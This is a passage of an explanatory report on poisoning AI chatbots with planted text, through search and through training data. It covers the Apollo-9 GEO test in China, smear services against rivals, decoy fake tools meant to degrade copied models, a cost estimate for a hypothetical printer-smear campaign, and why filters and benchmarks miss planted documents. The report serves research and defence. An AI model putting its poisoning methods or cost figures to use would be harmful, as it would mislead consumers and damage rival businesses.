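The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, November 2026), analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. The rate didn't rise before the election, which suggests that it came from the way assistants choose sources rather than from a coordinated campaign. These sources appeared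 most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't fully explain the rate either.

Some researchers still believe in grooming. Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025), in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods*, argued that even the newest models of the time were vulnerable. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots in the European Union give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. But the estimate relies on the 18% that Maristany de las Casas found, and hardly any of those sources belonged to the Pravda network. Even so, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Pravda sites from its training data as a precaution.

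For Arden, the contrast with the data-void study suggests that, at least for search, the amount of competing text matters more than the amount of false text. Millions of articles gave Pravda only a tiny share of the citations on a subject covered worldwide, while a single page on an established site got into more than half of the answers when nobody else had written about its subject.

### Telling the routes apart

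Suppose Brill hears that a chatbot has been calling the B40 unreliable. Brill needs to know whether the chatbot found the claim by search or learned it in training, because removing a page won't fix a model that has already learned the claim. Four checks can help Brill tell which.

Brill can start by switching search off and asking again. If the claim remains, the chatbot didn't just find it on the web, but it could still have come from training, a saved memory of earlier conversations, or an ordinary error. If the claim disappears, search probably supplied it, though training may have influenced which pages the model searched for. Brill should repeat the question several times, because answers vary. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's answers disagreed about 17% of the time on whether a false claim was true.

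Some products don't let users switch search off. Brill could test the version that developers use through a programming interface, but that version may behave differently from the public chatbot. Guerra and colleagues found that the two versions matched for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, the think tank Demos tested how models handled claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and OpenAI objected that one of the models had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

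If Arden published its page after the developer had stopped collecting training data, the model can't have learned the claim from that page. An older page could have influenced the answer through either training or search. The date on a page may also be wrong, and an earlier copy may exist elsewhere. Developers usually give a single training cutoff, but they may use newer text in post-training, so the model could still have been trained on a page published shortly after the cutoff.

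A link to Arden's page in a chatbot's answer shows that the system found the page, but not that the claim came from it. The model might have already learned the claim in training and then searched for a source to support it. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

A missing citation proves even less, because a system can use a page without citing it. In five of the 504 answers in the data-void study, the system used a page's invented content without linking to the page. When Nestaas and colleagues used one page to promote or suppress another, 80% of the successful attacks produced an answer that never mentioned the page responsible. In an analysis of ChatGPT's search records, Guerra and colleagues counted 229 cited pages and 9,358 that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited.

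Finally, Brill can compare older and newer versions of the model with search off. If only the versions trained after Arden published its page repeat the claim, training becomes a more likely explanation. With search on, the comparison is nearly useless, because an old model can find a new page. Developers also withdraw old models, so Brill may have no older version to test.

Even a clear difference between versions might have another cause. In a small comparison of ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-4o-mini and of Grok-2 with Grok-3, Alyukov and colleagues (*Model comparison appendix*, 2025) concluded that models of the same brand can differ in how they handle disinformation. A new version may have a different size, different post-training and different safety rules as well as newer data. Brill could ask both versions about similar printers that Arden never mentioned. If the newer version is harsher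 about all of them, Arden's page is probably not the reason.

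## Have companies planted false material against their rivals?

There is no publicly known case in which false text planted by a company about a rival changed a commercial model through its training data. Courts and regulators have documented companies lying about their rivals and companies publishing falsehoods to influence chatbots. Examples of a company planting false text about a rival to change a chatbot's answers are much harder to find. The table sorts the evidence by how close it comes to a case where this worked through training data.

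| Kind of evidence | What exists |
|---|---|
| Shown in a test | Invented products and events that chatbots found by search |
| Sold as a service | GEO firms that promise favourable answers, and a seller who said he could also smear a rival |
| Alleged against a rival | Accusations between companies, mostly about posts for human readers |
| Proved to have altered a model through training | No publicly known case |

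### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every year on March 15, World Consumer Rights Day, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV airs a programme about businesses that cheat their customers. The 2026 programme covered the GEO trade. CCTV's account, which Huanqiu republished as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, describes a test by an industry insider. He bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site and entered the details of the Apollo-9, a health wristband he had made up. The program wrote more than ten articles, with invented customer comments and a forged rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of the articles to accounts the insider had set up.

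Two hours later, he asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot praised its "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", nonsense phrases from the articles, and recommended it for older users. Over three days the insider published eleven more articles, eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. He then asked for a good health wristband without naming a brand, and two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

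Two hours is too short for training, so the false text must have come through search. The chatbot listed as its source an article posted that same morning. Much of the coverage still attributed the false text to training. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to firms that "poison AI training data". In Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026), a researcher complains of businesses that deliberately train models to promote their products. The usual Chinese word for the practice means "poisoning" and covers both training and search. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, objected to conflating the two in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报). He said people should first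 ask whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer.

Every question in the data-void study named the invented subject, but the second question in this test didn't name the Apollo-9, which had to compete with real wristbands. If the test's result is typical, a planted page can reach customers who have never heard of its claim. But CCTV didn't name the chatbots or say how many were tested and how many attempts were made to get the two successes. The test also promoted a product that nobody had ever reviewed, whereas Arden wants to discredit one that has real owners.

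The responses from AI companies don't settle much. According to Cheng, ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. Alibaba's statement is compatible with the test because the test relied on search. Some of the responses may also have come from the chatbots themselves, when reporters questioned them. 世界新聞網's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈*, a report in the Chinese-language World Journal, attributes similar replies to the chatbots by name, and DeepSeek's includes the words "as an AI model".

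The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users still received the false recommendation the day after the broadcast, but that within a week most chatbots were explaining that the Apollo-9 wasn't real.

### What the sellers offer

CCTV also interviewed the head of Liqing GEO, whom it identified only by his surname, Li. He said that so many people were poisoning AI systems that information online had become unreliable. He added that businesses "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning, even as they themselves do it", according to a translation by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Li, who sells the means to poison AI systems, was describing the prisoner's dilemma from the experiment with four competing products.

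Li then said, without being asked about rivals, that a company that couldn't raise its own ranking could still poison a competitor's. When the reporter suggested the word "smear", he agreed that this could be done. Using mobile phones as an example, he said that a chatbot's answer has room for five brands, or ten at most, and that a brand spending over 100 million yuan a year on advertising could afford a few million for poisoning. He said GEO firms did this work for brands. His remarks are good evidence that the trade thinks it could supply smears. But he named no client or victim and had software to sell, so they are weak evidence that anyone has bought one.

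Most of the documented business consists of companies promoting themselves. The manager of another GEO firm told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone, says a three-month subscription to such services costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). Nobody seems to know how big the trade is. For 2025, The Star cites an estimate of almost 35 billion yuan for China, while MGR Online's *แฉขบวนการ ‘วางยา AI’ ในจีน! ใช้รีวิวปลอมปั่นแบรนด์กำมะลอติดอันดับแชตบอต* (2026), a Thai report, cites one of 250 million. The first is about 140 times the second, so the two research firms are probably counting different things.

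A leading GEO firm told the 21st Century Business Herald that it checked every article and published nothing false, but it also offered to bury complaints about a client, such as slow customer service, under large amounts of positive text (陈, 2026, *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*).

Regulators have fined two GEO firms for making false claims about themselves, but neither case involved a claim about a rival. According to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*, the Shenzhen market regulator fined one firm 50,000 yuan for inventing industry scores and posting them on several platforms so that AI systems would be more likely to cite its advertising. A Beijing regulator had fined another firm the same amount in June 2026 for making up a rating of 99.6 and a market share of 49%.

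A case in the Beijing Youth Daily's investigation comes slightly closer to planting false material against rivals. A little-known liquor brand placed articles on small websites saying that it had beaten Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, in an overall rating. Several AI platforms then included it in their top ten. The articles made a false comparison with named competitors but didn't accuse them of anything. Arden could do the same by inventing a test in which its own printer came first and the B40 second.

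Companies also use GEO to influence investors. Caixin Global reported in August 2026 that listed companies, their publicists and GEO firms meet before an earnings announcement to plan how chatbots will answer investors' questions about it. The GEO firm asks chatbots the questions investors are likely to ask, writes articles that favour the company's version, and places them on sites the chatbots draw on. It charges about 50,000 yuan a quarter. Caixin Global adds that clients also use these tools to plant damaging information about competitors. This is the clearest statement in the press that such attacks happen, but the report doesn't describe a particular one.

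To sell their services, the GEO firms guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a model will get the client's version. Attacks in the data-void study succeeded only 31% of the time, even with no competing text. Caixin Global supports its warning with the finding that 250 documents can corrupt a model, but that finding concerns a backdoor planted in training data. An article published a few weeks before an earnings announcement has to influence the model's answers through search.

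Western marketers have begun to worry about rivals too. Digiday interviewed several of them for its article *WTF is AI poisoning?* Charlie Marchant, who runs the search marketing agency ExposureNinja, described how a competitor could pay for forum posts, reviews and comparison pages that make another brand look worse. Jordan Parkes of the research company ZeroClick Labs said competitors can't really push a brand down in ChatGPT's rankings, "but they can definitely trash your reputation". Some of his clients already reply to hostile Reddit threads, hoping AI systems will pick up the correction along with the complaint.

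Charlie Terry, who heads another agency, CEEK, thinks this is far harder than people assume, at least against established brands, because chatbots combine many sources. All three sell marketing services or research, and none named an attack. Digiday also points out that a rival's campaign is hard to tell from an honest bad review.

Ordinary errors probably cause trouble much more often than planted material does. Entrepreneur's *AI Just Told a Customer Something False About Your Company. Now What?* describes five kinds of problem found by its author's publicity agency, which has checked monthly since early 2025 what chatbots say about its clients. The most common is an answer that leaves the client out. The others are outdated facts, confusion with a similarly named business, descriptions that put the client in the wrong industry, and old complaints that dominate the answer. None of the five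 is sabotage by a competitor, although the agency could easily mistake a planted complaint for a real one.

### Smears written for people

Police and courts have dealt with much larger campaigns against companies, but not ones aimed at language models. In February 2026, several carmakers told the Shanghai police about a long run of false stories alleging collapsing sales, hidden losses and dangerous batteries. Huanqiu reports that the police traced the stories to two people, Liang and Guo, and arrested them in March. The pair collected controversies about carmakers and had AI tools rewrite them as new articles. They posted these through about 4,000 accounts between one and six in the morning, when platforms checked posts less carefully. A police officer explained that the AI might leave out the crash that had caused a battery fire, so that the car seemed to have caught fire while driving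 normally.

Liang and Guo published more than 700,000 articles and earned just over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan per article, from platforms that reward new accounts for original posts. Internet Info Agency (2026) puts total views at 80 million, or only about 114 per article. The two simply wanted clicks, and the police, in their account, mention neither a rival carmaker as a client nor any attempt to influence chatbots.

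OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) lists Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among the victims. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* (2026) adds the phone maker Huawei as a victim of groups that mass-produced defamatory articles with AI. The police closed more than 8,000 accounts. Gizchina's *How China's "Black Traffic" Industry Targeted Xiaomi* (2026) describes a campaign with nearly 10,000 accounts that also made its money from traffic. All three reports appeared within a week in April 2026, and they may partly describe the same investigation.

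Carmakers also accuse each other. VOI's *China Cracks Down on Online Defamation Network* says several reportedly use social media to spread negative information about competitors. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, accused a Japanese carmaker of hiring marketing accounts to disparage Li Auto's products and fill comment sections with attacks. An executive at Dongfeng Nissan replied that his company had always followed industry standards. Li Auto said it had evidence and would take legal action. The accusation remains unproven, and Li Xiang didn't complain about training data. Comment sections are a place to influence buyers, though they may also end up in training data, as the work on planted comments showed.

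Courts have sometimes confirmed that a competitor was responsible. China Daily's *SPC pushes for protection of fair competition* (2025) reports a ruling that three Beijing companies had invented and spread false information that made a Shanghai competitor look disreputable. The posts hadn't named the company, but the evidence included comments from readers who recognised it, which a chatbot might not have done.

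A case from Wuxi, in eastern China, resembles Arden's plan more closely. Mondaq's *AI를 이용한 타인 제품 허위 평가 기사 날조•편승 트래픽 유도 행위의 부정경쟁* summarizes it in Korean. A software company used AI to write large numbers of articles about a competitor's stock-management software and published them on its own website, with links to its product above and below the text. The court ordered the company to pay damages for unfair competition. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Anti-Unfair Competition* (2026) explains that in September 2026 the court named in its title included AI-generated fake product reviews in a list of cases meant to guide lower courts.

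A court has found that a company published false, AI-written reviews of a rival's product on its own site. The company did this to attract people who were searching for the rival's software and lead them to its own. The articles didn't have to be negative to work, and it is unclear from the summary whether they were. The court also found that the articles had caused "data pollution", meaning that they filled the internet with junk. It made no finding about an AI model.

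### Traps and decoys between AI developers

Technology companies have planted false data for one another to collect, though usually to catch or hinder copying. The best-documented example predates chatbots. In February 2011, Google publicly accused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of copying its results. Google's engineers had long suspected this, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*, they had tested it by inventing about 100 search terms that nobody would type, such as the one in the article's title, and making Google return an unrelated page of their choice as the top result for each. One of these pages was a theatre seating chart, NDTV reports.

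About 20 Google employees then searched for these terms and clicked on the planted results, using Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar and a feature called Suggested Sites switched on. Engadget reports that within two weeks, about seven to nine of the 100 planted results appeared in Bing. In AFP's *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat* (2011), a Microsoft executive called the experiment "a spy-novelesque stunt" and said that Bing used many inputs, only one of which was data from customers who had agreed to share it.

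This is probably the nearest thing to a proven case, because a company planted false data and the data changed a competitor's product. But Bing was a search engine rather than a language model, and the search terms were nonsense, so nothing else on the web contradicted the planted results. Even so, more than nine in ten never appeared in Bing. Those that did appear caused no harm to Bing's users, who had no reason to enter such terms. Google compared the planted results to marked banknotes, which police use to trace stolen money. They were meant to reveal whether Bing was using Google's results, so they worked as soon as they appeared in Bing, whether or not they made it worse.

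A more recent example was meant to degrade models trained on a competitor's recorded answers, a practice called distillation. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, by including an internal debugging file in a routine update. A programmer who read the code, alex000kim (2026), found a setting for "anti-distillation". When it is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's servers to add descriptions of fake tools to the instructions the model receives. Tools are programs the model can use, for example to open a file. Anyone recording this traffic to train a competing model would record the fake tools too. The security company Trend Micro interprets the code in the same way.

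The leaked code doesn't show whether Anthropic ever used the decoys, because its servers would have to add them and it could switch the feature on or off remotely. There is no evidence that a competitor trained a model on them. If one did, its model would probably sometimes try to use tools that don't exist. That would be a form of sabotage, though a defensive one, because the false data would reach only a company that was copying. Brill, by contrast, did nothing to provoke Arden's pages. The decoys could stop being purely defensive if somebody published the recorded traffic as a public dataset, since developers who had copied nobody might then train on them too.

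Another measure in the leaked code replaces some of the model's text with a summary, so that anyone trying to copy the model has less to learn from. This withholds information but doesn't falsify it, and alex000kim found that it applied only to Anthropic's own staff.

### Would it pay?

The lack of a proven case could mean that nobody has tried, that attempts have failed, or that they succeeded unnoticed. Considering what an attacker would gain may help narrow down these possibilities.

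The delay is a serious drawback for a seller like Arden, because Brill may have replaced the B40 with a newer printer by the time a developer releases a model trained on Arden's pages. A broader lie, such as a claim that all of Brill's printers wear out early, would stay useful for longer. But Arden would still have to pay for it now, with no guarantee of any effect.

The delay also makes planting documents in training data hard to sell as a service. According to the Beijing Youth Daily's investigation, GEO firms demonstrate their results by asking chatbots the same questions before and after the work. They treat the job as basically complete once the answers mention the client in the right terms. One manager told CCTV that AI systems change every week, so his firm has to keep publishing to hold a client's position, which suits a business that sells subscriptions. A claim planted in training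 data might or might not appear in a new model next year, and if it did, the firm couldn't show the client that it had caused it.

Smearing a rival is also often less profitable than praising oneself. Suppose that Arden, Brill and eight other companies share the printer market equally, and that Arden's lie drives away 90 of Brill's customers. If those customers spread evenly among the nine remaining companies, Arden gains ten and its other competitors gain 80. A lie that attracted all 90 to Arden would be worth nine times as much. This may be why nearly all the documented cases involve self-promotion. A smear makes more sense in a market with only two serious competitors, or where, as Li suggested, a brand needs to take another brand's place on a short list.

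The price is unlikely to deter anyone. Li told CCTV that placing an article costs a few dozen yuan. In the experiments on brand preferences, about 520,000 planted tokens shifted a large base model by 11 points. That is roughly 390 articles of 1,000 words, which at 50 yuan each would cost about 19,500 yuan, or under $3,000. But most of them would never reach a training set. Only 1.2% of saved documents survived into Olmo 3's training mix. At that rate, Arden would need 32,500 articles, costing about 1.6 million yuan ($235,000).

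This calculation is very rough. It assumes that the number of false tokens matters more than their share of the data, and that a commercial model would respond like a much smaller one. It also leaves out post-training and the accurate reviews of the B40. Even the higher figure, though, is less than the "few million" yuan that Li thought a phone brand could spare.

A company can more easily deny planting false material if a model learns it in training than if a chatbot looks it up online. The chatbot in the Apollo-9 test listed the article it had used, and anyone could have followed the link, but a claim learned in training usually comes without a source. Each party can also deflect blame. According to the Beijing Youth Daily's investigation, a brand can say the GEO firm acted alone, the GEO firm can say it only optimised content, and the AI platform can say it only collected what was there.

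Text on the open web may also reach every developer's model. That suits Arden, although it gives more people a chance to notice the pattern. It is a drawback, however, for an AI developer that wants to damage only one competitor. A developer can avoid this problem by sending fake tools only to someone who is recording a model's traffic, which may be why the developers' known measures look more like decoys than like Arden's web pages.

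A campaign aimed only at training data looks like a bad investment for most companies. But a company that plants pages to influence search results may also get them into training data at no extra cost. False text can also end up there without anyone intending it. If Liang and Guo's 700,000 articles averaged just 300 tokens, they contained about 210 million tokens of false or distorted text about carmakers and other businesses, four times the largest amount in the experiment on planted comments. The police told the platforms to take the articles down, but that wouldn't remove any copies that crawlers had already saved. It is unknown whether any model has learned from the articles.

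## Can planted documents be found before training?

A developer could delete planted documents before training if it could recognise them, but nothing in the text of a well-written falsehood shows that it is false. A page claiming that three in ten B40 printers break down within a year looks much like one claiming that three in a hundred do. A filter has only the text, so it can't check either figure against the printers' actual breakdown rate.

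The usual filters are not designed to find planted documents. *Olmo 3* reports that length rules removed about 40% of the initial web documents and symbol rules removed another 22%. Other common filters look for spam, gibberish, abuse or poor style, and a plausible false product report has none of these.

Quality filters may score false text higher than ordinary web text. Zhang and colleagues ran two quality classifiers on the prose in Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty text. One gave it a slightly higher average score than web text that had already passed a set of filters (1.21 against 1.14). The other put 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of unfiltered English web pages. Removing text that is hard for a language model to predict wouldn't have helped either, because Poison Fountain's prose was more predictable than ordinary web text. They also compared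 the poisoned texts from three published attacks with their clean originals, and the two versions passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a training set contains a billion documents, of which 250 are planted. That many were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, though Arden might need far more. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones, which is generous given the results above. It would then flag:

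planted documents: 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

honest documents: 999,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be planted. A person who could judge one document a minute would need about 80 years of full-time work to check all the flagged documents. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine document in four million. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also calls exhaustive inspection of large pretraining sets infeasible and recommends one automated cleaning method mainly for smaller, curated sets.

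However, the developer doesn't have to read the flagged documents. It could delete all ten million and lose only 1% of its data, far less than Olmo 3's developers threw away. This is the best argument for using an imperfect detector. But the false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly. A detector for planted product claims would mostly flag product claims, so the deleted documents might include a large share of the honest negative reviews on the web.

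A flagged document is much more likely to be planted if the developer knows which product to check. If 5,000 documents mention the B40, including all 250 planted ones, the same detector flags 248 planted documents and only about 48 honest ones. But before training, the developer doesn't know to check the B40 rather than any other product on sale.

### Copies and coordinated publishing

Near-duplicate detection works when an attacker reuses text. One of the crawler traps that Zhang and colleagues studied served the same few pages under many addresses, and its 179 archived pages contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two traps generated new text for each address or request, and removing duplicates would have eliminated only 16 of their 525 pages. Since an AI model can write 250 different articles as easily as one, Arden has little reason to publish copies.

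A developer could instead look for signs of coordination, such as many pages that make the same unusual claim within a few days. No one seems to have published a test of this on pretraining data. Detecting coordination there would probably be harder than it was for the police who traced the two people behind the 700,000 articles about carmakers, because social media platforms record which account posted what and when. A web document in a training set usually comes with little more than an address and the date of the crawl. Honest publishing can also look coordinated. If Brill really recalled the B40, hundreds of pages would repeat the same failure rate within a week.

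Knowing how an attack works may not be enough to filter it out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on fine-tuning data in which one covert attack survived 11 defences.

### Judging the source

A developer can also screen pages by publisher rather than by content. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, blocked the Pravda sites and others on lists of known disinformation sources. *TildeOpen LLM* describes its treatment of Russian propaganda as the first of its kind in language-model training, to the developers' knowledge. The developers haven't formally tested the finished model for propaganda, so it is unclear how much the filtering achieved.

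Blocking works on Pravda because investigators have already exposed it. Arden's website belongs to an ordinary printer company, and nobody has put it on a blocklist. Olmo 3's blocklists, which mainly covered spam and adult sites, removed under 1% of the documents.

Zhang and colleagues suggest watching online communities where people announce their poisoning tools, which is how they found the three web addresses whose output had reached Common Crawl. But 88.5% of the tool output they found in the archive, 4,353 documents, came from two sites that no post in their data had disclosed. Both sites were run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. A company secretly planting lies about a rival has even less reason to announce it.

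Graf and colleagues propose a narrower check that treats readers' comments separately from the main text. At present, a planted comment can pass the filters because of the quality of the article above it. A text extractor could drop all comments, or keep only those that pass separate filters. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By their counts, this rule would affect under 1% of pages.

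They also propose comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating it as riskier if new comments have appeared. This narrows the search to recent additions, though most of those will be legitimate. Comparing the main text in the same way might catch an old site that has changed hands. Comparison can't help with a page that Arden published last month, because there is no earlier version.

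Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these proposals. Together they would make it harder to plant text on other people's websites, but they would do nothing about a false article on Arden's own site. Dropping comments would also hurt Brill, since satisfied B40 owners may well praise the product there.

Website operators can help too, for instance by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. Nearly four in five of the open comment forms the researchers found were on pages that use WordPress, so a change to WordPress's default settings could close many of them.

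### Checking the claims

The most direct approach is to check whether a document is true, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, but their results show that this is difficult. They gave six language models the same written criteria that human annotators had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves. Better models, or models that can search the web, might narrow this gap.

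*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a method that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical facts and the links between them. In principle, a developer could check training documents in the same way. But there is no obvious equivalent database for the failure rates of office printers, and one built from manufacturers' own figures would favour the manufacturers.

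Checking a false document also costs more than writing one. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used seven AI models to produce 5,880 false or misleading articles on subjects such as health and finance, and found that checking effective misinformation with AI agents cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. Some of the invented claims cited real institutions, and the agents couldn't settle them without experts or unpublished data. Arden's claim would be hard to settle for the same reason, because the best evidence against it is in Brill's repair records. The developer's disadvantage is also much larger than these ratios suggest, because it would have to check everybody's pages, while Arden pays only for its own.

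### Rewriting the text

Developers can have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove planted text. For each of four kinds of attack, they took 257 to 310 pages with planted comments that had already passed the filters. They split the pages into paragraphs and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

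| Attack | What the researchers looked for | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | The claim that one brand or company is better than another | 65.3% |

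A good paraphrase changes the wording of a document but keeps its meaning. It therefore stops attacks that depend on exact characters, including most backdoor triggers, but leaves about two-thirds of the false claims intact. Arden would need to plant about one and a half times as much text to make up for the loss.

Graf and colleagues didn't train a model on the rewritten pages, so the effect on a trained model could be larger or smaller than that. Only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer format. In their training experiments, planted text without labels for the question and answer had no lasting effect on the largest model, so losing the format might weaken the attack. On the other hand, rewriting can make a stranger's comment read like an encyclopedia entry. Rewriting each page several times would also produce varied versions of the same claim, and in Slocum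 and colleagues' experiment, variety helped false claims influence a model's answers to indirect questions.

### Records of origin

OWASP's 2025 entry advises developers to vet their data suppliers, record where their data came from and how they have changed it, and track changes between versions of a dataset. One tool it recommends for keeping these records is an ML-BOM (machine-learning bill of materials), a list of the components and datasets that went into a model.

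These measures could expose a dishonest supplier or show that somebody altered a file after the developer collected it. But Arden's page would pass, because the record would correctly name Arden's website as the source and the text would match what Arden had published.

Records are more useful once somebody has found a falsehood, because the developer can then look up everything else from the same source. They helped Zhang and colleagues confirm that the gibberish page in FineWeb came from the Nepenthes maze. Records matter even more for Poison Fountain because it generates new text for every request, leaving no fixed wording to search for. A developer that rewrites its pages needs to keep each new version linked to the original address.

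### What strict filtering would remove

An honest reviewer who found that three in ten B40s broke down would write much the same page as Arden did. A filter strict enough to remove Arden's page would probably remove the reviewer's too, and models would learn less about bad products. Filtering by reputation could also remove honest reviews, because a one-person website that tests printers may have few links and no track record, just like a site that Arden set up to spread its claim.

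Existing filters remove a lot of good text. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation but a far larger share of Poison Fountain's faulty prose.

Filters for abusive or sexual language also make many mistakes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on sentences from Common Crawl, and two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. This isn't a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a blocklist of sexual terms picked out 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

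*Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the blocklist used for the C4 dataset also removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Developers can't rely on quality filters to do the same job with less harm. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that these filters left most toxic text in place and still removed mentions of some groups more than others.

None of these filters was built to find false product claims. But a filter for planted documents would also have to rely heavily on wording, so it would probably make similar mistakes.

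Deciding how strictly to filter is hardest for less-used languages. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the available text in such a language. The developer therefore has more reason to filter strictly, but less text to spare. Even for Russian, which has plenty of text, TildeOpen's developers accept that their strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

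### What commercial developers disclose

The big AI companies publish little about how they filter their data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model and its safety, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". In the paragraph on training data, it doesn't explain what the classifiers look for.

Disclosures made under European law give some detail about sources but hardly any about filters. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl as a source, so a page of Arden's that Common Crawl had saved could have been considered for that model. The summary's only sentence on filtering is about removing illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Under an optional heading for other information about data processing, Anthropic wrote "Not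 applicable".

The European Commission's template for public summaries of training data, which Anthropic filled in, has no question about false or planted text. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the law behind it is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which covers 80 of these summaries, still criticises them as vague and incomplete.

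California also requires developers to describe their training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an independent assessment, grades companies on 100 points. Three of these concern how companies process data, but none covers what they do about false documents.

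Developers may have good reason to keep some details of their filters secret. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study the published filters of open models and adjust their text to get past them, although their own attempt to do this brought no significant improvement. A secret filter is harder to study, but it also leaves Brill with no way to know whether the developer checks for planted documents at all.

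## Can the falsehood be found in a finished model?

Before releasing a model, developers test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. Benchmarks seldom ask about a particular company's products, and one wrong answer would hardly change the score. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. If one concerned the B40 and Arden's pages led the model to get it wrong, the score would fall by 0.007 percentage points.

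A lower score can also wrongly suggest poisoning. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false claims about capital cities, its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. A matched control trained on true ones lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference was small enough to be chance. False statements about the spleen gave a similar result, with a drop of 8 points and a difference of 0.2 from the control. In both cases, the extra training itself caused most of the drop.

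### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues in Nature Medicine, is the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers started from the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, which came up in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. In the first tests, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the genuine material on one group of topics with false text. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on those topics and on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted.

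The researchers then replaced a smaller share of the training data, 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%), with misinformation about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. Tangermann quotes this result, their most-cited, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level, which seems to be a share of all answers rather than an increase.

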